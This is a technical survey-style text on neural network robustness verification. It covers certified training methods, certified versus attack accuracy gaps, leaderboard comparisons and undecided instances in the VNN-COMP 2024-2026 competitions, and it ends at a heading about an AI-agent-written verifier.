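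α,β-CROWN missed two counterexamples in 1,000 seconds but later found them in under 30, which the time limit can't easily explain. The settings are a more likely cause, because the original run used the standard configuration, while competition entrants could choose their own parameters. SuperSimple found the same 11 counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, including those two, so a plain PGD attack was enough to find them. The hardware may also have differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time or settings.

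For each of the 12 counterexamples found in the competition, the fastest tool needed less than nine seconds. This is weak evidence that most of the 21 open instances are robust, since verifiers tend to run attacks only briefly at the start and then spend most of their time on proofs. With only three timeouts per network, the sample is also too small to show which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at ε = 2/255.

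### How many more inputs a longer run settles

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) recorded how runs progressed over 600 seconds. They tested α,β-CROWN on 11 sets of instances, and two other branch-and-bound verifiers, VeriNet and Oval, on the sets each supported.

On Marabou, a set of 500 CIFAR-10 instances, the verifiers settled nearly all the instances they could in the first ten seconds. Each settled only 11 to 15 more by the time limit, which was 60 times as long. α,β-CROWN finished with 307 instances (61.4%) undecided, so its undecided share at ten seconds must have been about 64%. The extra time lowered that share by no more than 3 points.

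Exponential growth helps to explain this. If each further split doubles the number of cases, a verifier given 60 times as much time can split only about six more ReLUs (2⁶ = 64). Raising the limit from 360 to 1,000 seconds would allow one or two more. An input that needs 20 more splits would stay undecided under either limit. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits needed, which may be why new relaxations and cutting planes have often helped more than longer runs.

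On other networks, a longer time limit can help more, depending on the verifier. On a convolutional MNIST network with 929 instances, α,β-CROWN settled only one instance after the first ten seconds, while Oval settled 19 and VeriNet 70. Running past ten seconds therefore reduced the undecided share by 7.5 percentage points for VeriNet and 0.1 for α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN still settled the most instances overall (918, compared with 868 for VeriNet and 842 for Oval).

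The choice of verifier mattered much more on a fully connected MNIST network with 960 instances. With the same 600-second limit, α,β-CROWN left 9.6% undecided, VeriNet 39.6% and Oval 55.2%. α,β-CROWN spent up to the first 240 seconds of each run using a mixed-integer solver to tighten its bounds, and the instances it settled took about 67 seconds on average. A much shorter limit would probably have left many of these undecided. The 240 seconds were 40% of the time limit, so a run with a 60-second limit might not match the first minute of a 600-second run. In that case, counting the instances a 600-second run had settled after 60 seconds would not give the undecided share for a 60-second limit.

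### Stopping hopeless runs early

Over all 11 sets, α,β-CROWN settled 5,785 of 7,519 instances and used about 326 hours on a GPU. The other 1,734 instances timed out at 600 seconds each, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of that time.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which runs would time out. Every ten seconds, it receives measurements such as the number of cases so far and the current lower bound on the margin. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds a chosen threshold, the run stops and the instance counts as "unknown". The threshold sets the trade-off between running time and the number of instances settled. Adding up the published results for α,β-CROWN gives these totals.

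| Confidence needed to stop | Hours | Settled | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 325.8 | 5,785 | 23.1% |
| 99% | 71.4 | 5,768 | 23.3% |
| 90% | 48.9 | 5,744 | 23.6% |
| 50% | 35.1 | 5,625 | 25.2% |

At the 99% threshold, α,β-CROWN took 22% of the original time and lost 17 instances. Ten of those came from a single network on which only one run had originally timed out, so the classifier had almost no timeouts to learn from. Across all verifiers and instance sets, the method took 36% of the original time on average. At the 50% threshold, α,β-CROWN took 11% of the original time but lost 160 instances, which raised the undecided share by 2.1 points.

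These savings are somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on runs they had already completed, and trained separate classifiers for each verifier and set of instances. Someone with a new network would first have to let a sample of runs continue to the limit, and the totals leave out the time those runs would take.

The most useful measurements for α,β-CROWN were the number of cases and the current lower bound. The number of unstable ReLUs helped little, although it largely determined the running time of Tjeng and colleagues' solver. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because 600 seconds was too short to explore all the cases. The number of unstable ReLUs limits how deep the splitting can go, but a run that times out may stop long before it reaches that depth.

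A predicted timeout doesn't show whether an image is robust, so certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound under early stopping. But early stopping can lower C and widen the gap, as a shorter time limit can. A reader who sees only C and A could mistake the wider gap for a weaker verifier, even though α,β-CROWN's bounds and attack haven't changed.

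## Leaderboards of certified accuracy

A leaderboard ranks published results by certified accuracy on one dataset at one radius. Most entries present a new training method, so each brings its own network, and often its own verifier, time limit and attack as well. Unlike in the tests on fixed networks, R can differ between two leaderboard entries:

change in C = change in R − change in (R − C).

A new entry can top the leaderboard because its network is more robust, its verifier is stronger, or its network is easier to verify. A narrower gap, R − C, is just as ambiguous, since a network that is easier to verify lowers it even if the verifier stays the same.

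### Training a network to be verifiable

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Certified training, in its original form, lowers a bound that a verifier computes. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound bᵢ on the margin over each wrong class i, and the training loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−bᵢ)).

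This is never less than the true worst-case loss within the radius. It is small only when the intervals guarantee that every margin is well above zero.

The two small networks described earlier compute the same margin with different weights, so the true worst-case loss is 0.644 for both. The interval bound is −0.4 for the first network and 0.1 for the second, which gives L_IBP values of 0.913 and 0.644. Training with L_IBP therefore favours the second network.

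Training with tighter relaxations usually produces worse networks than training with looser ones. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites earlier work that attributes this to a loss surface that is less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Interval training also limits what a network can learn, because keeping the intervals narrow requires small weights or inactive ReLUs.

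Newer methods mix the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP uses the loss

L = (1 − α) L_PGD + α L_IBP,

where L_PGD is the loss on the image that PGD finds. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is interval training. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues settled on α = 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only over a small box around an adversarial example. The box has a tenth of the full radius at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255.

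Neither mixed loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately, but verification takes more computation. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimated that 0.97% to 1.26% of ReLUs were unstable after interval training, and 1.53% to 3.42% after MTL-IBP.

### What the narrower gap costs

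CTBench is a software library that trains networks with each of these methods under similar conditions. All the networks are seven-layer convolutional networks called CNN-7, and the verifier is MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results in percent. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training. For comparison, a CNN-7 with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of unaltered images correctly.

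| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | A | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 | about 36 |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 | about 42 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 | 0.20 |
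| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 | 0.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 | 0.61 |

At 2/255, interval training almost eliminates the gap, but ordinary accuracy is 21 points lower than with PGD training and attack accuracy 16 points lower. MTL-IBP recovers about half of the lost ordinary accuracy and most of the lost attack accuracy. At 8/255, certified training matches PGD training on attack accuracy but trails EDAC by more than 6 points, and it loses more ordinary accuracy than at 2/255.

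Ranking the certified-trained networks at 2/255 by gap size would put them in the wrong order. The MTL-IBP network's gap is 30 times as wide as the IBP network's, but the MTL-IBP network must be more robust because its R is at least 64.41% and the IBP network's is at most 56.10%.

The attacks differ between rows. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, and both PGD and MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples on the certified-trained ones. The gap therefore equals the undecided share only for the certified-trained networks.

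Certified training probably also reduces the part of the gap that comes from attacks missing adversarial examples. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that about a third as many ReLUs switched between on and off near the test images after interval training as after EDAC. With fewer switches, the loss changes more smoothly, which makes adversarial examples easier to find with gradient-based attacks.

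### Results from 10, 100 and 500 images

The entries of "about 0" are based on very little data. Mao and colleagues tried MN-BaB on the first ten test images for each adversarially trained network, and it certified none of them in the time allowed. If none of n randomly chosen images is certified, the 95% upper limit on C is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten images.

De Palma ran a larger test on similar networks, using the first 500 images and a different verifier, OVAL. OVAL certified 1.2% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, so "about 0" seems right for both. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, CTBench also lists a PGD-trained network at about 0, but OVAL certified 17.4%. Both results may be correct, because the networks and verifiers were different. Even if the true C were 17.4%, a random sample of ten images would include no certified images about 15% of the time.

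The SoK on certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li is an older and broader benchmark. It compares verifiers on 100 images per dataset and uses accuracy under PGD as the upper bound on robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues consider it outdated. They quote its best certified accuracies as 89% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where newer methods exceed 93% and 62%.

A sample of 100 images also limits how finely a benchmark can separate its entries. The standard error of a share p measured on n random images is

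√(p(1 − p)/n).

A certified accuracy of 51% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 61%. On 10,000 images the standard error is 0.5 points. Two networks that score 51% and 56% on separate samples of 100 images could easily have the same true certified accuracy.

The gap has a smaller standard error if the attack and the verifier run on the same images, because it is then the share of images that survive the attack but are not certified. A gap of 10 points on 100 images has a standard error of 3.0 points. If the empirical and certified accuracies came from two separate samples of 100 images, the standard error would be about 7 points. A gap of zero on 100 images is compatible with a true gap of up to 3 points.

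Comparing networks on the same images helps for a similar reason. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified-trained MNIST networks had a proof for each of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. All six had one for 9,180 images, and none did for 452. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and 0. Because all six networks agree on 96% of images, random variation in which images are chosen affects the difference between two networks' scores much less than it affects each score.

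These formulas assume a random sample, but the first few hundred images of a test set may not be one. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma certified 5.6% of the first 500 images for one network but 13.96% of the full set of 50,000. The difference is 8.36 points, while the expected sampling error is only about 1.5 points.

On TinyImageNet, the same paper lists another network with a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.30%. Subtracting these figures would give a negative gap, because the certified accuracy comes from the first 500 images and the attack accuracy from all 10,000. On the full set, the certified accuracy is 27.88% and the gap is 4.42 points.

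### CIFAR-10 results since interval training

Gowal and colleagues established interval training in 2018. The table lists the certified accuracy of later methods on CIFAR-10, with attack accuracy in brackets where available. The figures for 2020 to 2023 are the original published results, as quoted by Kaulen and colleagues and by De Palma. A dash marks a detail missing from these comparisons.

| Year | Method | Verifier and limit per image | Attack | C (A) at 2/255 | C (A) at 8/255 |
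|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | – | – | 53.97 | 33.38 |
| 2021 | IBP, improved | – | – | 52.85 | 34.97 |
| 2022 | SortNet | Lipschitz bound | – | 56.94 | 40.39 |
| 2023 | SABR | – | – | 62.84 | 35.13 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | OVAL, 1,800 s | – | 63.24 | 35.44 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP in CTBench | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | PGD and MN-BaB | 64.41 (67.69) | 35.41 (36.02) |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | OVAL, 600 s | AutoAttack | 64.60 (70.71) | 35.52 (36.80) |
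| 2026 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | AutoAttack | 65.08 (68.39) | 35.84 (36.69) |

CC-Dist is De Palma's method, and AD-CERT comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Both use distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is an adversarially trained network that is accurate but nearly impossible to verify. In CC-Dist, the network learns to imitate the teacher's activations just before the last layer, while in AD-CERT it learns to imitate the teacher's class probabilities.

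At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 11 points from 2020 to 2026, and 9 of those points came by 2023, with SABR. A CNN-7 from the 2026 competition benchmark described earlier reached 66.04% under α,β-CROWN, higher than any entry in the table. The gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy has not narrowed. It was 3.28 points for MTL-IBP in CTBench, 6.11 for CC-Dist and 3.31 for AD-CERT.

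At 8/255, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has risen by less than a percentage point since 2021, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. De Palma trained six CC-Dist networks, whose mean certified accuracy was 35.05% ± 0.50 points (95% confidence interval). The table lists the result for the first of these networks, 35.52%.

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 and needs no search for a proof. Its architecture ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. Changing each pixel by up to ε can reduce the margin between two class scores by at most 2ε, so any image with a larger margin is robust. Because SortNet's lead comes from its architecture, that lead is not evidence about the branch-and-bound verifiers used for the other entries.

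### How much of the progress is tuning

Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the main training methods, giving each method an equal tuning budget. Changing a method's settings often raises ordinary accuracy but lowers certified accuracy, or the reverse, so they looked for each method's Pareto front rather than a single compromise. The Pareto front is the set of networks for which neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. They tried 300 configurations per method and benchmark, scored them with fast incomplete verifiers, and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on a selection of the best.

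The older methods gained the most at 2/255. CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94%, 7 points above its 2020 result, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 71.52% to 76.33%. MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP by 9.3 points in certified accuracy in the original publications, but by 3.6 points with equal tuning and the same verifier. At 8/255, plain interval training had the highest certified accuracy in the comparison with earlier results, at 35.35%.

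The paper's main comparison reports no attack accuracy, so it cannot show whether retuning widened or narrowed the gap. Its results on time limits are somewhat reassuring, since cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. Total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. The paper describes the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give six- to sevenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

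Another weakness of most of these leaderboard results is that researchers chose the training settings by their results on the test images. De Palma did this in the main experiments, as did Kaulen and colleagues. When Kaulen and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning, the fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

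Tuning on the test set leaves the proofs valid, but it selects networks that happen to do well on those images, so certified accuracy is likely to be lower on new images. Choosing by certified accuracy also favours networks that the verifier handles well, which may make the gap narrower than it would be on new images.

### CC-Dist and AD-CERT under equal conditions

In the published results at 2/255, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by only 0.48 points of certified accuracy. The two papers used different verifiers, time limits, teachers and training code. Melis and colleagues therefore trained both methods in CTBench with the same teacher and settings, and checked both with α,β-CROWN. These are the results in percent.

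| Method and conditions | Ordinary accuracy | A (AutoAttack) | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, original paper | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.60 | 6.11 |
| CC-Dist, equal conditions | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 | 10.17 |
| AD-CERT, equal conditions | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 | 3.18 |

AD-CERT's lead grew to 5.40 points, more than ten times the published difference. Almost all of the change comes from CC-Dist, whose certified accuracy fell by 4.80 points while its attack accuracy fell by only 0.74.

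Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference from the original CC-Dist experiment, and acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist. But the verifier also changed, from OVAL to α,β-CROWN, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the teacher's. Running α,β-CROWN on De Palma's own networks would separate them. The new training run would explain the drop if α,β-CROWN certified about 64.6% of the images, while the verifier would explain it if that figure were about 60%.

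Even under equal conditions, we can't tell whether the CC-Dist or the AD-CERT network is more robust, because robust accuracy R lies between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-Dist and between 65.20% and 68.38% for AD-CERT.

Repeating a verification can also shift the result slightly. In another table, Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 65.08% for AD-CERT with the same ordinary accuracy of 79.21%, so this is probably the same network verified twice. The difference may come from their use of several kinds of graphics processor.

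### A narrow gap as a merit of the network

For someone who needs guarantees, a narrow gap is worth some loss of accuracy. De Palma compared a CC-Dist network with its teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The teacher had an ordinary accuracy of 88.23% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.26%, but OVAL certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The CC-Dist network's ordinary accuracy was 6.7 points lower and its AutoAttack accuracy was 2.6 points lower, but OVAL certified 64.4% of the same images.

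Kaulen and colleagues want the field to go further in this direction, by aiming certified training at networks that can be verified quickly and by no longer raising time limits to get a few more proofs. By that standard, a network that needs 1,000 seconds of branch and bound for many of its images is worse than one that reaches the same C with a few seconds per image.

However, a network can be easier to verify without being more robust. The teacher's R could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. Better verifiers later showed that many of the undecided images for the fixed networks discussed earlier were robust. If the same is true of the teacher, it is more robust than the network trained to imitate it, and the narrower gap came with a loss of some real robustness.

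The gap on a leaderboard is much less useful as a measure of the verifier. In CTBench, MN-BaB with the same time limit left a gap of 0.11 points on one CIFAR-10 network and about 72 points on another with the same architecture, so the gap depends on the network as well as the verifier.

The best training setting also depends on the verifier. De Palma varied how strongly CC-Dist makes a network imitate its teacher. At 2/255, stronger imitation steadily raised ordinary and attack accuracy, while certified accuracy rose and then fell. Certified accuracy peaked at weaker imitation when the networks were verified with only interval bounds and CROWN than when they were verified with branch and bound. A stronger verifier therefore makes it worth training a network that is harder to verify, so part of the verifier's improvement raises ordinary accuracy instead of narrowing the gap.

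Melis and colleagues found a similar pattern on TinyImageNet when they reduced the weight α on the interval loss. Ordinary and attack accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply. The networks with the highest certified accuracy can also take longer to check. At 2/255, De Palma estimated that verifying a CC-Dist network on the full test set would take about 30 hours, compared with 20 hours for a network trained the same way without a teacher, which had lower certified accuracy.

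## Undecided instances in the verification competition

Leaderboard entries can differ in network, verifier and time limit at once. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, removes most of these differences by giving every verifier the same instances and time limits. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's purpose as a fair comparison of tools and common standards for running them.

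Many instances test properties other than image robustness. One benchmark checks networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and another checks whether a network's predictions for a database stay within an error bound. A proof shows that the property holds for every allowed input, and a counterexample is an allowed input that violates it.

### Rules and scoring

Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, and choose a time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark of 100 instances can allow an average of 3.6 minutes for each. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded the cap, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours. Each team picks one of three equally priced types of cloud machine, two of which have a graphics processor, and the organisers run all the tools.

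The teams also vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half the teams form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026, and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in the regular track.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. If a tool guesses and is right with probability p, its expected score is

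10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p exceeds 93.75%. Guessing on a hard instance therefore rarely pays, and a cautious tool leaves it undecided.

The organisers then rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has:

benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) / (highest points of any tool).

A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

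### What a score of 100 leaves out

A score of 100 means that no other tool did better, regardless of how many instances remain undecided. In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on three benchmarks but left 40 of 200 instances undecided on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers, 9 of 45 on one of traffic-sign classifiers, and 22 of 60 on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports two sets of scores, which differ in how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. Under the more lenient check, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 points on 16 benchmarks, the highest possible total, although it left 71 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances undecided.

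Under the stricter check, α,β-CROWN's CIFAR-100 score was only 67.9, because a tool called NNV received credit for 190 proofs. There are only 200 instances, so at least 19 of those proofs must conflict with the 29 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. The next section examines such conflicts. α,β-CROWN's score differed by 32 points between the two checks, even though it left the same number of instances undecided under both.

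Something similar happened in 2026 on a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the attention mechanism used in language models. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. If ACT's proofs are correct, α,β-CROWN failed to verify 77 robust images. ACT's results call for caution because it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and proved only 35 CIFAR-100 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample on the vision-transformer benchmark, so the results neither confirm nor contradict ACT's proofs.

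In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN's average score was 97.7, while the average share of instances it settled was 93.4%. It left 208 instances undecided, 190 of them in five image-classifier benchmarks. The pooled undecided share, 6.2%, is low partly because nearly a third of all instances belong to safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers on which α,β-CROWN settled every instance.

### How proposers select the instances

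Some proposers remove easy instances before the competition. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, dropped every image that basic CROWN could prove robust, then picked 100 random images for each of two networks. About 18% of the remaining images have known adversarial examples. The team kept these images because they could expose false proofs. It filtered its TinyImageNet benchmark in a similar way.

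The team filtered images more strictly for the vision transformers, excluding those that a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove robust and those that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Nearly all the remaining images are therefore ones that neither method could decide.

Filtering can greatly increase the undecided share without changing any tool's results on any image. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, PGD and an incomplete verifier left 100 images (10%) undecided. Suppose basic CROWN could prove 400 of the 450 certified images. Dropping those 400 would leave 600 images and raise the undecided share to 16.7%. Also dropping the 200 misclassified images and the 250 that PGD broke would leave 150 images and raise the share to 66.7%.

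In general, if the filter removes a share e of the test images, all of them already settled, and a tool leaves a share u of the rest undecided, then

undecided share of the full test set = (1 − e) × u.

The benchmark descriptions don't give e, but the vision transformers' ordinary accuracy limits it. The two networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered images correctly, and PGD succeeds trivially on the rest, so at most about 62% of the test images can have passed the filter. α,β-CROWN's undecided share of 38.5% therefore corresponds to less than 24% of the full test set, and probably much less, because PGD and the CROWN-like method also removed correctly classified images.

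Other proposers adjust the difficulty in different ways:

- For a benchmark on power grids, the proposers varied the size of the perturbations and the allowed violation according to whether PGD could easily find a counterexample.
- ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. This makes a property harder to prove, but cannot change whether it holds.
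- The team behind the tool CORA gave its own benchmark of image classifiers a limit of only 30 seconds per instance, to encourage fast verification.

As with the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, the undecided shares on these benchmarks are not estimates for a full test set.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Several benchmarks return each year, which makes it tempting to read the change in their undecided shares as progress. The table gives α,β-CROWN's undecided shares for seven of them. The time limits are those of 2026, and YOLO is a benchmark for a simplified object detector. The last column is the standard error of the change if each year's instances are a fresh random sample,

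√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two undecided shares and n is the number of instances each year.

| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Undecided, 2025 | Undecided, 2026 | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| CORA | 180 | 30 s | 15.0% | 15.6% | +0.6 | 3.8 |
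| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 35.5% | 20.0% | −15.5 | 4.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 12.5% | 11.5% | −1.0 | 3.2 |
| Vision transformer | 200 | 100 s | 37.5% | 38.5% | +1.0 | 4.9 |
| YOLO | 72 | 300 s | 15.3% | 8.3% | −6.9 | 5.3 |

Only the CIFAR-100 change, from 64.5% of instances settled to 80.0%, is clearly larger than sampling error. It is 3.5 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 24 percentage points. The YOLO change is five more settled instances out of 72, or 1.3 standard errors. The changes for CORA, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers are far too small to interpret.

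The CIFAR-100 benchmark dates from 2022, but its proposers have since reduced it from four networks to two, so the 2022 totals are not comparable with these.

The standard errors apply only if the instances changed between the two years, and on several benchmarks they did. VNN-COMP asks proposers for a way to generate instances from a random seed. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances in both years, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples in 2025 but 418 and 662 in 2026. The correct answer to a fixed instance can't change, so at least 15 instances must be different. Instances also changed on a benchmark of malware classifiers, where the number of counterexamples rose from 19 to 29 out of 150. ACAS Xu, by contrast, always uses the same 186 combinations of network and property, and the results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in both years.

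If both years used the same 72 YOLO instances, sampling error could not explain the five extra results. They would be a real gain on those instances, but weak evidence of a gain on others.

### Whether verifiers improved on CIFAR-100

The known conditions for α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 were the same in both years. Both years' descriptions give the same two network architectures, the same filter and the same 100-second limit, and the team chose the same type of cloud machine, with an A10G graphics processor. Improvements to the verifier are therefore a natural explanation for the fall in its undecided share.

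However, other tools improved by similar amounts. NeuralSAT settled 112 instances in 2025 and 137 in 2026, a rise of 12.5 points. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, went from 86 to 119, a rise of 16.5 points. PyRAT's team switched to a machine with a graphics processor, which could account for much of the tool's gain.

The share of instances NeuralSAT settled rose by 12.5 points, even though its team used the same type of machine in both years and the two competition reports list the same version number for its code. If that version number is accurate, the instances themselves must have become easier. Easier instances could then account for all but 3 points of α,β-CROWN's gain.

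The entry may be out of date. A random draw of images would produce a rise as large as NeuralSAT's only about one time in a hundred, so either the draw was unusual, the way of generating instances changed, or the code changed. Running the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN on the 2026 instances would show how much of the improvement came from the verifier. For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues suggest benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

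### Benchmarks with nothing left to settle

The 45 networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, have only 300 ReLUs each, but the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 instances, and nine settled more than 95%. α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds.

α,β-CROWN left nothing undecided on 14 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and only one instance on each of three others. Further progress in verification can hardly show up in its results there. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, the minimal tool that runs PGD and then computes CROWN bounds, partly to identify such benchmarks. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 malware instances, so that benchmark barely separates a basic tool from the best ones. On CORA it settled 147 of 180, only five fewer than α,β-CROWN, although many instances are still open there.

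Fully settled benchmarks are still useful for studying weaker tools, because the correct answers are known. When a weaker tool leaves an instance undecided, it has missed a proof if the property holds and a counterexample if the property is violated. The table makes this distinction for SuperSimple's undecided instances on six benchmarks that α,β-CROWN settled completely. LinearizeNN concerns an aircraft taxiing controller, and the distribution-shift benchmark uses digits distorted by shearing.

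| Benchmark | Properties that hold | Violated properties | Proofs missed | Counterexamples missed | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 418 | 662 | 257 | 0 | 23.8% |
| ReluSplitter | 96 | 24 | 68 | 0 | 56.7% |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 47 | 85 | 9 | 50.5% |
| LinearizeNN | 59 | 1 | 45 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Distribution shift | 64 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 15.3% |
| Malware | 121 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0.7% |

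SuperSimple left 476 of these instances undecided, and in 467 of them (98%) the property holds. On five of the six benchmarks, its attack found every counterexample, so all the undecided instances were missed proofs. On ACAS Xu, its attack missed 9 of 47 counterexamples, which accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the 50.5% undecided. Missed proofs accounted for the other 45.7 points.

This strongly supports reading the gap as a measure of what the verifier misses when the verifier is as basic as SuperSimple. The support is weaker for strong verifiers, whose gaps contain far fewer missed proofs. The selection of benchmarks also matters, because those that the best tools can settle completely may be the ones whose counterexamples are easy to find. The power-grid benchmark is some evidence of this, since SuperSimple found none of the six counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found there.

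### Missed proofs and missed counterexamples on harder benchmarks

In the 2026 results for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 200 instances each, the correct answers for the undecided instances are unknown. However, each tool's separate counts of proofs and counterexamples still show whether the weaker tools fall behind on proofs, counterexamples or both.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 proofs | CIFAR-100 counterexamples | TinyImageNet proofs | TinyImageNet counterexamples |
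|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 104 | 36 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| N2v | 0 | 32 | 0 | 35 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 0 | 35 |

Apart from NNV, the tools found nearly the same number of counterexamples, while the number of proofs ranged from 0 to 139. PyRAT settled 41 fewer CIFAR-100 instances than α,β-CROWN, and 39 of the 41 were proofs. Almost all of the difference in undecided share between these tools therefore comes from robust images that the weaker tools failed to verify.

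SuperSimple proved no images robust, partly because the proposers had already removed every image that basic CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also tries CROWN with optimised slopes, which gives tighter bounds and might have proved some of the remaining images. It may not have had enough time, because it ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

NNV and N2v come from the same group at Vanderbilt University but search for counterexamples differently. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and found 12 counterexamples on CIFAR-100. N2v uses PGD and found 32, but proved nothing. NNV left 95 instances (47.5%) of this benchmark undecided, and other tools found adversarial examples for at least 21 of them. Counting all 95 as missed proofs would overstate the share of missed proofs by at least 10.5 percentage points.

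On TinyImageNet, the gap between accuracy under SuperSimple's attack and α,β-CROWN's certified accuracy is 13.0 points. α,β-CROWN left only 11.5% of instances undecided, because it found at least three counterexamples that SuperSimple's attack missed. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 20.0 points, and α,β-CROWN left 20.0% of instances undecided.

The traffic sign benchmark is the main exception to the pattern. Its networks round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, so their outputs change in jumps, and gradients probably give attacks little useful information. No tool proved any instance. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. The property was therefore false in at least 35 of PyRAT's 44 undecided instances, so a tighter relaxation could not have proved them.

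### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding agent

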